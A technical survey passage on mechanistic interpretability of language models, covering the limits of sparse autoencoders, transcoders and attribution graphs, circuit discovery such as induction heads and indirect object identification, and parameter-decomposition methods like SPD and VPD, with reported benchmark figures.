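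Makelov and colleagues found that reconstructions reduced GPT-2 small's performance by 10% with an SAE trained on text from the task under study and by 40% with one trained on general text. Researchers can avoid this loss by adding the remainder, x − x̂, as an extra part. The network then behaves exactly as before, but it would with any dictionary, even a useless one, because the parts and the remainder always add up to x.

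The training text also affects which latents an SAE finds. According to Sharkey and colleagues, Kissane and colleagues found that SAEs trained on ordinary text generally lacked good latents for refusing a harmful request, while SAEs trained on chat conversations had them. A dictionary describes the network's activations on one sample of text and may leave out what the network does on other text, so a missing latent doesn't show that the network lacks the feature.

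### Usefulness on practical tasks

If SAEs find the features that a network really has, their latents should be good for detecting and changing properties. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) summarises three disappointing results from 2025:

- Kantamneni and colleagues used small groups of latents to detect properties of text. These did worse than logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on the raw activations, including when training examples were few or badly labelled.
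- Wu and colleagues tried to steer models by changing latents. Simply asking the model for the desired behaviour worked better. So did adding a difference in means, which is the average activation on text with the property minus the average on text without it.
- A team at Google DeepMind found similar problems on a safety-related detection task and announced that it was giving SAE research a lower priority.

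These results are stronger evidence against SAEs than against the linear representation hypothesis, because the methods that beat SAEs also treat properties as directions. Logistic regression detects a property with a single probe direction, and a difference in means is a direction too. The comparison also favours these methods in one respect, because they need someone to name the property and label examples first, whereas an SAE can find a property that nobody was looking for. Kantamneni and colleagues found one latent that classified sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical more accurately than the test set's official labels. But Sharkey and colleagues add that usually no small set of latents matches the property a user wants.

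Some of the benchmarks that researchers use to compare SAEs are also unreliable. Chanin checked six of them, partly with artificial data whose true features he knew. One, called targeted probe perturbation, tended to give lower scores the longer an SAE trained. Another, spurious correlation removal, scored a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 imperfect ones. The best was a detection test that uses 113 sets of data, and even that had trouble separating variants of one design. A further problem is that detection can be too easy. On the artificial data, small groups of latents detected single features with over 99% accuracy for almost every SAE, although the average cosine similarity between the latents and the true features was only 0.56 to 0.79. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

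### Random networks and random dictionaries

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if SAEs find equally good features in random and trained networks, the quality of those features can't be evidence of learning. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models, which are open language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers that had the same average and spread. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE and then tried to identify, from the descriptions, which tokens activated them.

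The scores were often similar, particularly in the larger models. Both versions did far better than a control in which each token received a new random vector at each appearance. A possible explanation is that language is already sparse, since most words are rare, and a random network preserves much of that structure. An SAE can then find a latent for a particular word, and the description of it will be correct. The latent reflects real structure in the activations, even though that structure didn't come from training.

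The same study also found that latents from later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract properties, while those in the random models still responded to only one or a few. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, includes a similar comparison on Pythia-1B, in which the SAEs from the trained model did clearly better on most tests that use labelled data. Their largest advantages were in detecting properties and in spurious correlation removal. Chanin's audit makes the spurious correlation result hard to interpret, and the detection result also needs caution, because any probe tends to do worse on a random model.

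Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the network unchanged and made part of the SAE random. In one version, they fixed every decoder direction at its random starting value. In another, called soft-frozen, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The table compares soft-frozen SAEs with fully trained ones on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. Higher scores are better on every measure.

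| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a property with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The decoder directions in the soft-frozen SAEs are only partly random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 to the starting direction leaves room for a new component 0.6 times as long as the whole direction, so a latent that starts out perpendicular to a real feature can end up with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to it. That may be enough to do well on these tests. With the decoder completely fixed, the share of variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to around 0.6, so learning the directions does help. But the fully random decoder still matched the trained SAE at detecting properties in at least one setting. A dictionary of more than 70,000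 latents will contain some that happen to correlate with almost any property.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. That seems right. The results don't rule out that SAEs find some genuine features, but high scores on these tests are weak evidence that a given latent is one of them.

### Does the network use the same summands?

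Of the four tests, the editing test most directly addresses the claim that the network uses an SAE's summands, because it changes the activation and observes the effect. To make a model treat Paris as a city in Japan, for example, researchers copy some latents' values from its activation for "Tokyo" to its activation for "Paris". The model should then say that Paris is in Japan but that people there still speak French. An automatic search chooses which latents to copy. If the dictionary can express the difference between the two activations, the search can often build the right change from several latents, even if none of them is a unit that the network uses. Success shows that the combined change has the intended effect.

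To show that a network uses a particular latent, researchers would also have to show that later layers read its amount, and that depends on the weights. An SAE covers only the activations at one point. A transcoder comes closer, because it imitates the step from a layer's input to its output. For an MLP with input x, it learns

MLP(x) ≈ W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

A transcoder's equation resembles an SAE's, but the encoder reads the layer's input and the decoder writes the layer's output. Each latent works like a rule that adds one direction to the output if the input contains another. Researchers also train transcoders for sparsity, so only a few rules apply to each token. They can link the rules of successive layers to build the attribution graphs used to study circuits.

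A transcoder still assumes additivity, since it treats the layer's output as a sum of separate contributions, each with its own threshold. It also has its own weights, so it can imitate the layer well and still have different parts. For example, a transcoder made of ReLU latents would need two latents, like P and N in the earlier example, to copy a single wire, which has no neurons. If the training data contained only positive inputs, one latent would be enough to fit it, but the copy would fail on negative inputs. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that because a transcoder uses functions of a different form from the network's own, it is hard to relate the transcoder to the network's weights and nonlinearities, or to use it to predict how the network will behave on a different kind of text.

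Superposition may also make the weights harder to interpret. If features overlap, so do the connections between them, and some apparent connections will be side effects of the overlap that serve no purpose. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread suggests that researchers may be able to fully analyze a network's mechanisms only if they can ignore these interfering connections.

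## The case for circuits as parts joined by connections

An accurate list of features would describe what an activation contains at one point in a network, but not how the network gets from one layer's features to the next. The car detector that Olah and colleagues found in an image-recognition network responds to windows above wheels. A detector for wheels above windows would have the same parts and differ only in its connections. Researchers who treat circuits as the parts of a network therefore include the connections in their explanations, along with whatever those connections join.

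### Nodes, edges and everything left out

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit in the usual way, as a subgraph of the network's computational graph that captures how the model does a particular task. The graph's nodes are components such as attention heads and MLPs, and an edge from one node to another means that the second takes the first's output as part of its input.

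In a transformer, a component has an edge to nearly every component in later layers, because they all share the residual stream. The stream is a sum, so we can cut the edge between two components by subtracting the earlier one's output from the later one's input, without subtracting it from any other component's input.

Researchers also have to decide what replaces the outputs of the nodes and edges outside C, since the later layers still need an input. They can use zeros, averages, random noise or the values from a different text, and this choice can change which circuit they find. Bushnaq and colleagues studied how a small language model closes the bracket in "< u , v", using pieces of its weight matrices as nodes. One circuit of 14 pieces predicted the closing bracket correctly when they removed all the other pieces entirely. It failed completely when they instead removed a different amount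 of each of the other pieces, using a search to find the most damaging combination. When they used that search to build a circuit for a similar prediction, closing the bracket straight after "u", the circuit had 162 pieces.

### Where a transformer adds and where it multiplies

In very small transformers, we can work out the connections from the weights. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) did this for models with attention heads but no MLPs, ignoring the rescaling of the residual stream before each layer.

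Let tᵢ be the token at position i, written as a vector with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. The embedding matrix, W_E, turns tᵢ into the starting vector of the residual stream. The unembedding matrix, W_U, turns the final vector into logits, which are scores for each possible next token. If there are no layers in between, the logits are W_U W_E tᵢ. This model's output depends only on the current token, so it can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

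Adding one layer of attention heads gives

logits at i = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ W_U W_OVʰ W_E tⱼ

Here Aʰᵢⱼ is the share of head h's attention that goes from position i to position j, and the matrix W_OVʰ determines what the head copies. Each term is the product of the matrices along one path from a token to the output, and the output is the sum of these terms. Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion because it multiplies out a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term per path.

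The attention shares also depend on the tokens. Head h gives each pair of positions a score,

scoreᵢⱼ = (W_E tᵢ)ᵀ W_QKʰ (W_E tⱼ)

and a function called softmax turns the scores for position i into positive shares that add up to 1. Softmax is nonlinear, and raising one share lowers the others. But if we record the shares during one run and then hold them fixed, the logits become a linear function of the tokens. This is called freezing the attention patterns. It lets researchers study what a head copies separately from how it chooses where to copy from.

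The same separation limits what a single head can do. Its score relates the current token to an earlier one, and W_OVʰ relates the earlier token to the next token, but nothing in the head relates all three. Suppose a head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely. It must then also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in their one-layer models.

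A head in a second layer reads the sum of the starting vector and whatever the first layer added. If we call these eᵢ and aᵢ, the score becomes

(eᵢ + aᵢ)ᵀ W_QK (eⱼ + aⱼ) = eᵢᵀ W_QK eⱼ + aᵢᵀ W_QK eⱼ + eᵢᵀ W_QK aⱼ + aᵢᵀ W_QK aⱼ

A one-layer model has only the term eᵢᵀ W_QK eⱼ. In the other three terms, the first layer's output affects where the second layer's heads attend. The effect can come through the position that is attending (the query side) or the position that may receive attention (the key side). Elhage and colleagues call these Q-composition and K-composition.

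A second-layer head can also copy what a first-layer head has written. This is called V-composition. It adds paths to the logits, each containing the product of two heads' copying matrices, W_OVʰ² W_OVʰ¹. For example, if both heads copy from the previous token, the pair copies from two tokens back. With 12 heads in each of the two layers, there is one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 through two heads.

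V-composition fits an additive picture fairly well, because each pair of heads acts like one extra head whose output is added to the sum. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied, ablating all of these pairs while keeping the attention patterns fixed made the model's predictions only slightly worse. Q-composition and K-composition can't be treated as extra heads in this way, because they change the attention patterns.

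### How two heads complete a repeated phrase

The best-known product of K-composition is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has appeared before. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model should continue with "Sally". Two heads do this in three steps:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it. At "Sally", it copies "Aunt" into the residual stream, so this position now has a trace of the preceding token as well as its own token.
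2. In the second layer, the induction head compares the final "Aunt" with the traces at earlier positions. "Sally" gets the highest score, because its trace matches.
3. The induction head copies the token at "Sally" to the final position, which raises the logit for "Sally".

The comparison in the second step is the term eᵢᵀ W_QK aⱼ, with the final "Aunt" as i and "Sally" as j.

Neither head could do this alone. At the final "Aunt", the previous-token head can supply only the comma before it. Without the traces, the induction head could match the final "Aunt" with the earlier one, but the earlier position contains no information about what came after it. If we cut only the edge from the previous-token head to the key side of the induction head, both heads still run but can no longer complete the phrase. Swapping the heads' layers has the same effect, because the traces would arrive too late.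 The composition of this ability to complete repeated phrases is therefore structural, since it fails Wimsatt's first condition for an aggregate, that the parts can change places.

Elhage and colleagues tested this account on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right positions. This is strong evidence for the account, because knowing which tokens usually follow which doesn't help with random tokens. Elhage and colleagues also report that large language models form many induction heads in the same way.

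### Finding a circuit by swapping activations

Larger models have too many paths to expand them all, so researchers usually search for circuits by changing activations and observing the output. The standard historical example is indirect object identification, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied in GPT-2 small. The model has to continue a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) later measured its accuracy on the task at 79.7%.

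An experimenter pairs this clean text with a corrupted text that has a different answer. Here we can change the second "John" to "Mary", which makes the right answer "John". There are then two ways to test a component:

- Noising starts with the clean text and replaces the component's activation with its value from the corrupted text. If the output moves away from "Mary", the component belongs in the circuit.
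- Denoising starts with the corrupted text and restores the component's clean activation. If the output moves towards "Mary", the component belongs in the circuit.

Noising tests whether the model can still produce the answer without the information a component normally supplies, while denoising tests whether that information is enough to restore the answer. The two methods can select different components because noising tends to miss components that can substitute for each other, and denoising tends to miss those that work only in combination.

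Chen and colleagues report that most methods use noising. The simplest methods test the edges one by one and remove those that make little difference. Faster methods estimate the effect of every edge at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes. A third group gives each edge an adjustable number for how much of it to keep, then trains these numbers to find a small set of edges that preserves the output.

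### The circuit for choosing a name

Wang and colleagues' circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, sorted into seven classes. Heads in one class, called name movers, copy the answer to the end of the sentence. Another class, the S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject), suppresses the repeated name by turning the name movers' attention away from it. Much of the S-inhibition heads' effect therefore comes through their connections to the name movers, and a list of what each head writes directly to the output would not include it.

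Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by three criteria:

- Faithfulness: the circuit should do the task about as well as the whole network. If D measures the difference between two outputs, D(C, G) should be small.
- Completeness: the circuit should contain everything that contributes to the task. If we remove any set of parts, K, from both the circuit and the network, the two should still behave alike, so D(C without K, G without K) should be small for every K.
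- Minimality: the circuit should contain nothing unnecessary. For each part, there should be some situation, perhaps with other parts already missing, in which removing it changes the circuit's performance.

A circuit can be faithful without being complete. For example, it might contain one name mover but leave out another that can take over. The circuit would do the task well. But if the first name mover were removed from both the circuit and the full network, the circuit would fail while the network would still do the task.

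Testing completeness this way takes a great deal of computation, since 26 heads can form about 67 million sets. Chen and colleagues instead follow later work in removing the whole circuit from the network and measuring how much performance on the task falls. Arora and colleagues used a similar test for their agreement circuit. This test needs only one removal, but it can't show whether the circuit and the network respond alike when some of the circuit's parts are missing.

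Wang and colleagues concluded that the three criteria supported their explanation but also pointed to gaps in it. Their units were whole attention heads, and a single head can do unrelated things in different texts. This is one reason Ameisen and colleagues wanted smaller nodes.

### From transcoders to attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues make their nodes from the latents of a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP, whereas a cross-layer transcoder imitates all of them together. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The imitation of the MLP at layer ℓ is

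MLP_ℓ ≈ D₁,ℓ a₁ + D₂,ℓ a₂ + … + D_ℓ,ℓ a_ℓ

where aₖ lists the activations of the latents that read from layer k, and Dₖ,ℓ contains the directions that they write at layer ℓ. The team trained these transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million latents, of which about 235 were active per token.

Replacing every MLP with the transcoder's imitation gives a replacement model, in which the attention heads still run as usual. Because each layer's mistakes affect the layers after it, the team also builds a local replacement model for each prompt. This model adds an error term wherever the imitation differs from the real MLP, and holds the attention patterns and the rescaling of the stream at their values in the original model. Its output for that prompt is therefore exactly the same as the original model's.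 The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the transcoder is accurate, as with the remainder of a sparse autoencoder.

An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the likeliest outputs. The edge from a latent s to a latent t has the strength

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of s, and w(s→t) adds up every linear route from s to t, including those through the frozen attention heads. All the incoming edges to t add up to its value before its threshold, so within one prompt the latents combine additively except at the thresholds. An error node sends edges out but has none coming in, because nothing in the graph explains it.

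The complete graphs can have millions of edges, even for a short prompt. An algorithm removes the nodes that have little influence on the output, and researchers then group similar latents by hand. In one graph, Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two kinds of route. Some latents determine the last digit and others estimate the size of the answer, and their contributions combine to give 95. To test this, the team reversed the activations of the latents for a number ending in 6, and the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit was what we would get by adding 9 to 9. But reversing the latents for a number ending in 9 gave 91, whereas the same reasoning predicts 92. The experiment supports the separation between the two kinds of route better than it supports any exact account of the arithmetic.

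Cross-layer connections make the graphs shorter but sometimes change the mechanism they show. When the prompt was an analogy between Zagreb in Croatia and Copenhagen, a graph made with ordinary transcoders had a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The cross-layer graph merged them into latents in the first layer, which made it easier to read. But Ameisen and colleagues also found that some Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, after which the two groups reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph hid this interaction. If the original model has the same interaction, the simpler graph has the wrong connections.

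### How closely the graphs match the model

The hardest test is to run the replacement model without error terms. In this test, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model matched the original model's next token on about 50% of prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original model got wrong and easy ones where it was more than 80% confident.

Two less strict scores measure how much of a graph consists of unexplained errors. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes comes from something other than errors. This differs from the completeness of a circuit, because a graph can have few error nodes and still describe a mechanism that the original model doesn't use.

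Later work has tried these methods on other models. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations have replicated and extended the attribution graphs. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents an open software library for building attribution graphs and tests it on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares ways to divide a fixed number of active latents among the layers.

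| Source of the graphs | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, ordinary transcoders, one example prompt | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Ameisen and colleagues, cross-layer transcoder, same prompt | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| *CLT-Forge*, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK*, equal budget for each layer, 100 prompts | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK*, budget shared across layers, 100 prompts | 0.617 | 0.902 |

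These scores aren't evidence of steady progress from 2025 to 2026, because the studies used different models and prompts. Pruning a graph also lowers its scores, because the removed nodes count as errors. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, light pruning left 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87, while the default settings left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70.

Tests in other kinds of model also suggest that errors build up when researchers replace many layers. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that an image classifier performed close to normal when transcoders replaced only its late MLPs, but got worse when they replaced those in all layers for every part of the picture. In *DifFRACT* (2026), transcoders replaced all 32 MLPs under study in an image generator. The new pictures kept the overall composition and placement of objects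 but lost fine details such as textures and small objects.

None of these measurements tests whether the connections are right. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by ablating latents in the original model and comparing the effects on later latents with the influence the graph had predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72 (1 would mean the graph ordered the effects perfectly). They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. The predicted size of an effect became inaccurate much faster than its direction, and larger dictionaries made this worse. A graph may therefore describe effects over a few layers reasonably well but long chains of causes poorly.

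Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) question whether transcoders are the right source of nodes in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons gave a worse replacement model than transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result when they kept only the most active neurons in each MLP. But when they also trained one linear map to correct each MLP's output, the neurons reproduced the original model's predictions better than the transcoders did. The neurons still reconstructed the activations less accurately, which suggests that transcoders use some of their capacity on details that have little effect on behaviour.

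They also found that many transcoder latents are nearly copies of single neurons, with closely matching input and output directions. In late layers, these copies accounted for about half or more of all latent activations in the models they examined. The copies also responded to small changes in the input in much the same way as the real MLP, while the other latents mostly did not. This difference matters for circuits because an edge is a claim about how a change in one node affects another. The result doesn't settle the choice in favour of neurons, because transcoders had latents for many specific two-word phrases that no single neuron represented, and one set of transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons at the usual levels of sparsity.

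### Influence without the function

Attribution graphs omit some of the most important connections because the method freezes attention patterns. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the "Aunt Sally" example in Haiku, the graph linked the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally" but didn't show why the model had attended to the earlier one. The model matches the two occurrences of "Aunt" in the attention pattern, a step Elhage and colleagues had already explained in 2021 in much smaller models. Similarly, when Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, B, to the label B in the question without showing how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Bushnaq and colleagues report that Kamath and colleagues have since extended the graphs to attention layers, but without finding units that can span several heads.

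The graphs also leave out inactive latents, even when their inactivity is the explanation. Haiku has latents for being unable to answer a question, and latents for familiar names suppress them. A graph of a prompt about Michael Jordan would not show the suppressed latents, so the team had to compare prompts about him with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin to find this mechanism.

Studying the transcoder's weights directly, instead of analyzing one prompt at a time, avoids some of these problems but brings back interference, because two latents that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. Ameisen and colleagues found that a latent for naming a game often had its strongest connections to unrelated things. Connections were much clearer when the researchers considered only latents active on two-digit addition.

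Bushnaq and colleagues object more generally that an attribution graph records how strongly one node influenced another on a particular input, but not the function that relates them. A computational graph includes these functions, so anyone could use it to calculate the output. Doing this with an attribution graph would also require the original model. For example, the "Aunt Sally" graph gives the strength of the edge from "Sally" to the output, but not the rule that would make this strength fall sharply if the last word were "Uncle".

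The numbers can be inaccurate even as measures of influence. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two positions, whose scores would be equal except that one earlier component raises the first by 7. Softmax then gives the first position 99.9% of the attention. Based on the gradient, which measures the effect of a tiny change, removing the component would lower this share by less than one percentage point. Removing it actually lowers the share to 50%, because the two scores become equal.

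Bushnaq and colleagues apply the objection to their own graphs too, but still regard attribution graphs as a useful basic picture of how information flows. The objection is less severe for the latents in a transcoder graph, because each follows a known rule, adding up its inputs and applying a threshold. But the attention patterns, the rescaling and the error terms all come from running the original model on a particular prompt, so the graph cannot supply them for a new one.

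Path expansion produces a computational graph for a one-layer attention-only model, since the formula is enough to calculate the logits for any text. The explanation is long, though. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a full table of what a single head does with each token it copies has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding such a model to understanding a large database, where the procedure is fully understood but there is far too much for one person to hold in mind.

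## The case for splitting the weights into components

Path expansion explains a one-layer model from its weights, without a second network to imitate it. Parameter decomposition is meant to do something similar for larger models. It divides a network's weights into parameter components, which are vectors that add up to the full list of weights.

Training changes only a network's weights, so whatever procedure the network has learned must be in them. Its activations are the results of running that procedure on particular inputs. For this reason, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, look for a network's mechanisms in parameter space, where all the weights together form one long vector. The full vector implements everything the network does and the zero vector implements nothing, so a vector in between might implement one part. Suppose a language model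 has a single mechanism for the fact that the sky is blue. The weights involved could belong to many neurons in several layers, but together they form one vector in parameter space. Removing that vector should change what the model writes about the colour of the sky and nothing else.

Sparse autoencoders do not show which weights produce or use the features they find, and transcoders substitute a different kind of network. A transcoder is usually much wider than the layer it imitates, so it can carry out computations that the layer could not. By contrast, any combination of parameter components gives weights that the original network could have had. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the components as a different set of coordinates for the same weights.

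The approach assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on any one input. If it used all of them on every input, there would be no separable parts to find. The assumption is plausible, because weights have no effect when the activation is perpendicular to their input directions or when ReLU sets the result to zero. But Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that calling the components a network's true mechanisms requires accepting that real networks have true mechanisms.

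### Pieces that read one direction and write another

The simplest kind of matrix, apart from one full of zeros, has rank one. It reads a single direction and writes a single direction. We can write any weight matrix W as a sum of these pieces,

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_CV_Cᵀ

and its effect on an activation x is then

Wx = (V₁ · x)U₁ + (V₂ · x)U₂ + … + (V_C · x)U_C

Each piece takes the inner product of x with its read direction, V, and adds that amount of its write direction, U, to the output. Researchers call the pieces subcomponents, and a parameter component can consist of several subcomponents from different matrices.

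Every matrix has many decompositions of this kind, so we need a reason to prefer one. Take the three feature directions from the earlier example of superposition, which lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. A matrix that stores three inputs along these directions is

W = [ 1, −1/2, −1/2 ; 0, √3/2, −√3/2 ]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. We can split W by rows into two pieces, each of which reads a mixture of the inputs and writes one coordinate. Or we can split it by columns into three pieces, each of which reads one input and writes its feature direction. The split by rows has fewer pieces overall. But if only the second input is active, the split by rows needs both of its pieces, while the split by columns needs just one. Using as few pieces as possible on each input therefore favours one piece per feature, even though this gives more pieces than the matrix has rows.

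A piece can also read a nonzero amount without affecting the output. Suppose the next matrix has three pieces that read the three feature directions, followed by ReLU, and only the first feature is active. The first piece reads 1 and the other two each read −1/2, which ReLU turns into zero. Removing either or both of those two pieces, or half of one, leaves the output unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore distinguish a piece's subcomponent activation, which is the amount it reads scaled by the length of its write direction, from its causal importance, which is how far the network's output depends on it.

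### From attributions to random removals

The first of the three main methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), appeared in January 2025. Each of its components covers all the weights in the network. Braun and colleagues train the components to reduce three losses:

- The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of the components.
- For the minimality loss, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then runs the network with only the highest-scoring components and measures how far the output differs from the original.
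- The simplicity loss penalises active components that have a high rank or extend over more layers than necessary.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. In the toy model of superposition, it found one component for each feature. It also separated the functions in a network that computed more nonlinear functions than it had neurons, and in a version that spread those functions across several layers.

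APD was difficult to use on larger networks because every component takes as much memory as the whole network. Its gradient estimates can also be wrong, for the same reason that they are wrong for an attention head that attends almost entirely to one position. Later in 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which uses rank-one subcomponents instead of full-sized components. It replaces the gradient estimates with an auxiliary network trained to predict how much of each subcomponent can be removed on a given input, and tests the predictions by removing random amounts.

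In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted SPD to transformers. One test used a two-layer model trained to complete a repeated pair of tokens, which requires an induction head. The query, key and value matrices in the first layer each needed one subcomponent, and so did the query and key matrices in the second. These were important at nearly the positions one would expect from the usual account of induction heads. The second layer's value matrix needed 11 subcomponents, with about five needed at a time. Christensen and Smith think this is because the head has to copy any of 128 possible tokens, and a single direction can't carry enough information to tell them apart.

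Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and the other about Tiger Woods playing golf. The decomposition had 96 active subcomponents. Two in the first MLP were active only on parts of Bryant's name, and one was active only on "Woods". Suppressing these directions in the original model made the correct sport much less likely. The model could still name Tiger Woods when the prompt asked for golf's most famous athlete, so the edit affected the step from athlete to sport but not the reverse. However, two sentences leave most subcomponents unused, so training could fill them with computation that the original model never performed. To discourage this, they added losses that substitute the decomposed weights in only some of the layers at a time.

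### Four requirements and five losses

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, published adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It is the first of these methods to decompose a whole language model. The components have to meet four requirements:

1. They add up to the network's weights.
2. As few of them as possible matter on any one input.
3. Any mixture of the others can be removed, wholly or partly, without changing the output.
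4. Each component is as simple as possible.

The third requirement is much stricter than a test that removes all the unimportant components together. If two components push the output in opposite directions, removing both may change nothing, while removing only one changes the output, so VPD has to count both as important. The requirement also rules out a decomposition that memorises the right output for each training input.

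To meet the first requirement exactly, VPD adds a leftover term to each matrix. This is whatever the subcomponents have failed to account for:

Δ = W − (U₁V₁ᵀ + … + U_CV_Cᵀ)

The leftover term can have any rank, so it could hide complicated computation. VPD therefore always gives it a causal importance of zero, which means the network should work without it.

The causal-importance function is a separate transformer. It receives the activations that enter all the matrices under study and gives each subcomponent an importance, g, between 0 and 1 at each token position. VPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask,

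m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask has to be 1, so the subcomponent stays. If g is 0, the mask can have any value from 0 to 1. If g is 0.4, at least 40% of the subcomponent stays. The masked matrix is

W′ = m₁U₁V₁ᵀ + m₂U₂V₂ᵀ + … + m_CU_CV_Cᵀ + m_ΔΔ

Training adjusts the subcomponents and the causal-importance function together to reduce a weighted sum of five losses. Two of these losses use the KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical.

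- **Stochastic reconstruction.** VPD chooses the values of r at random, runs the network with the masked matrices and measures the KL divergence between its predictions and the original ones. This tests the third requirement on average.
- **Adversarial reconstruction.** VPD searches for the values of r that change the predictions most. Random choices rarely include the most damaging mixtures. When the team trained without this loss, the search could find mixtures whose reconstruction was worse than random.
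- **Importance minimality.** This loss adds up |g|ᵖ over all the subcomponents and token positions, to meet the second requirement. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 costs only 0.01 at the start but about 0.4 at the end, so by then there is a strong incentive to reduce small values to zero.
- **Frequency minimality.** If s is a subcomponent's total importance over a batch of text, this loss is proportional to s log₂(1 + s). A subcomponent that matters 8 times costs about 25, while two that matter 4 times each cost about 19 together.
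- **Leftover size.** This loss is the average squared entry of the leftover terms. It encourages the subcomponents to add up to the weights without help.

The frequency loss is there because a rank-one subcomponent isn't always simple. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some subcomponents had two unrelated jobs, one when their reading was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative, much like some neurons in Llama. Splitting such a subcomponent in two reduces the frequency loss, but it would not reduce the importance loss, because one half or the other would still be important each time. The team is not confident that this is the best penalty, and says that the field has no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

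### How well the pieces reproduce a small model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. They left out the embedding and unembedding matrices, which account for more than half of the parameters, and divided the other 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. Only about 10,000 of these were in use at the end of training. On average, 205 had an importance above zero at each token position.

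The table shows how well the model predicts text when only some of its subcomponents remain. Cross-entropy measures prediction error, so lower is better. Pretraining compute recovered is the share of its training compute that the original model needed to reach the same cross-entropy. Only the first row includes the leftover term.

| What remains | Cross-entropy | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
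| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Each subcomponent scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

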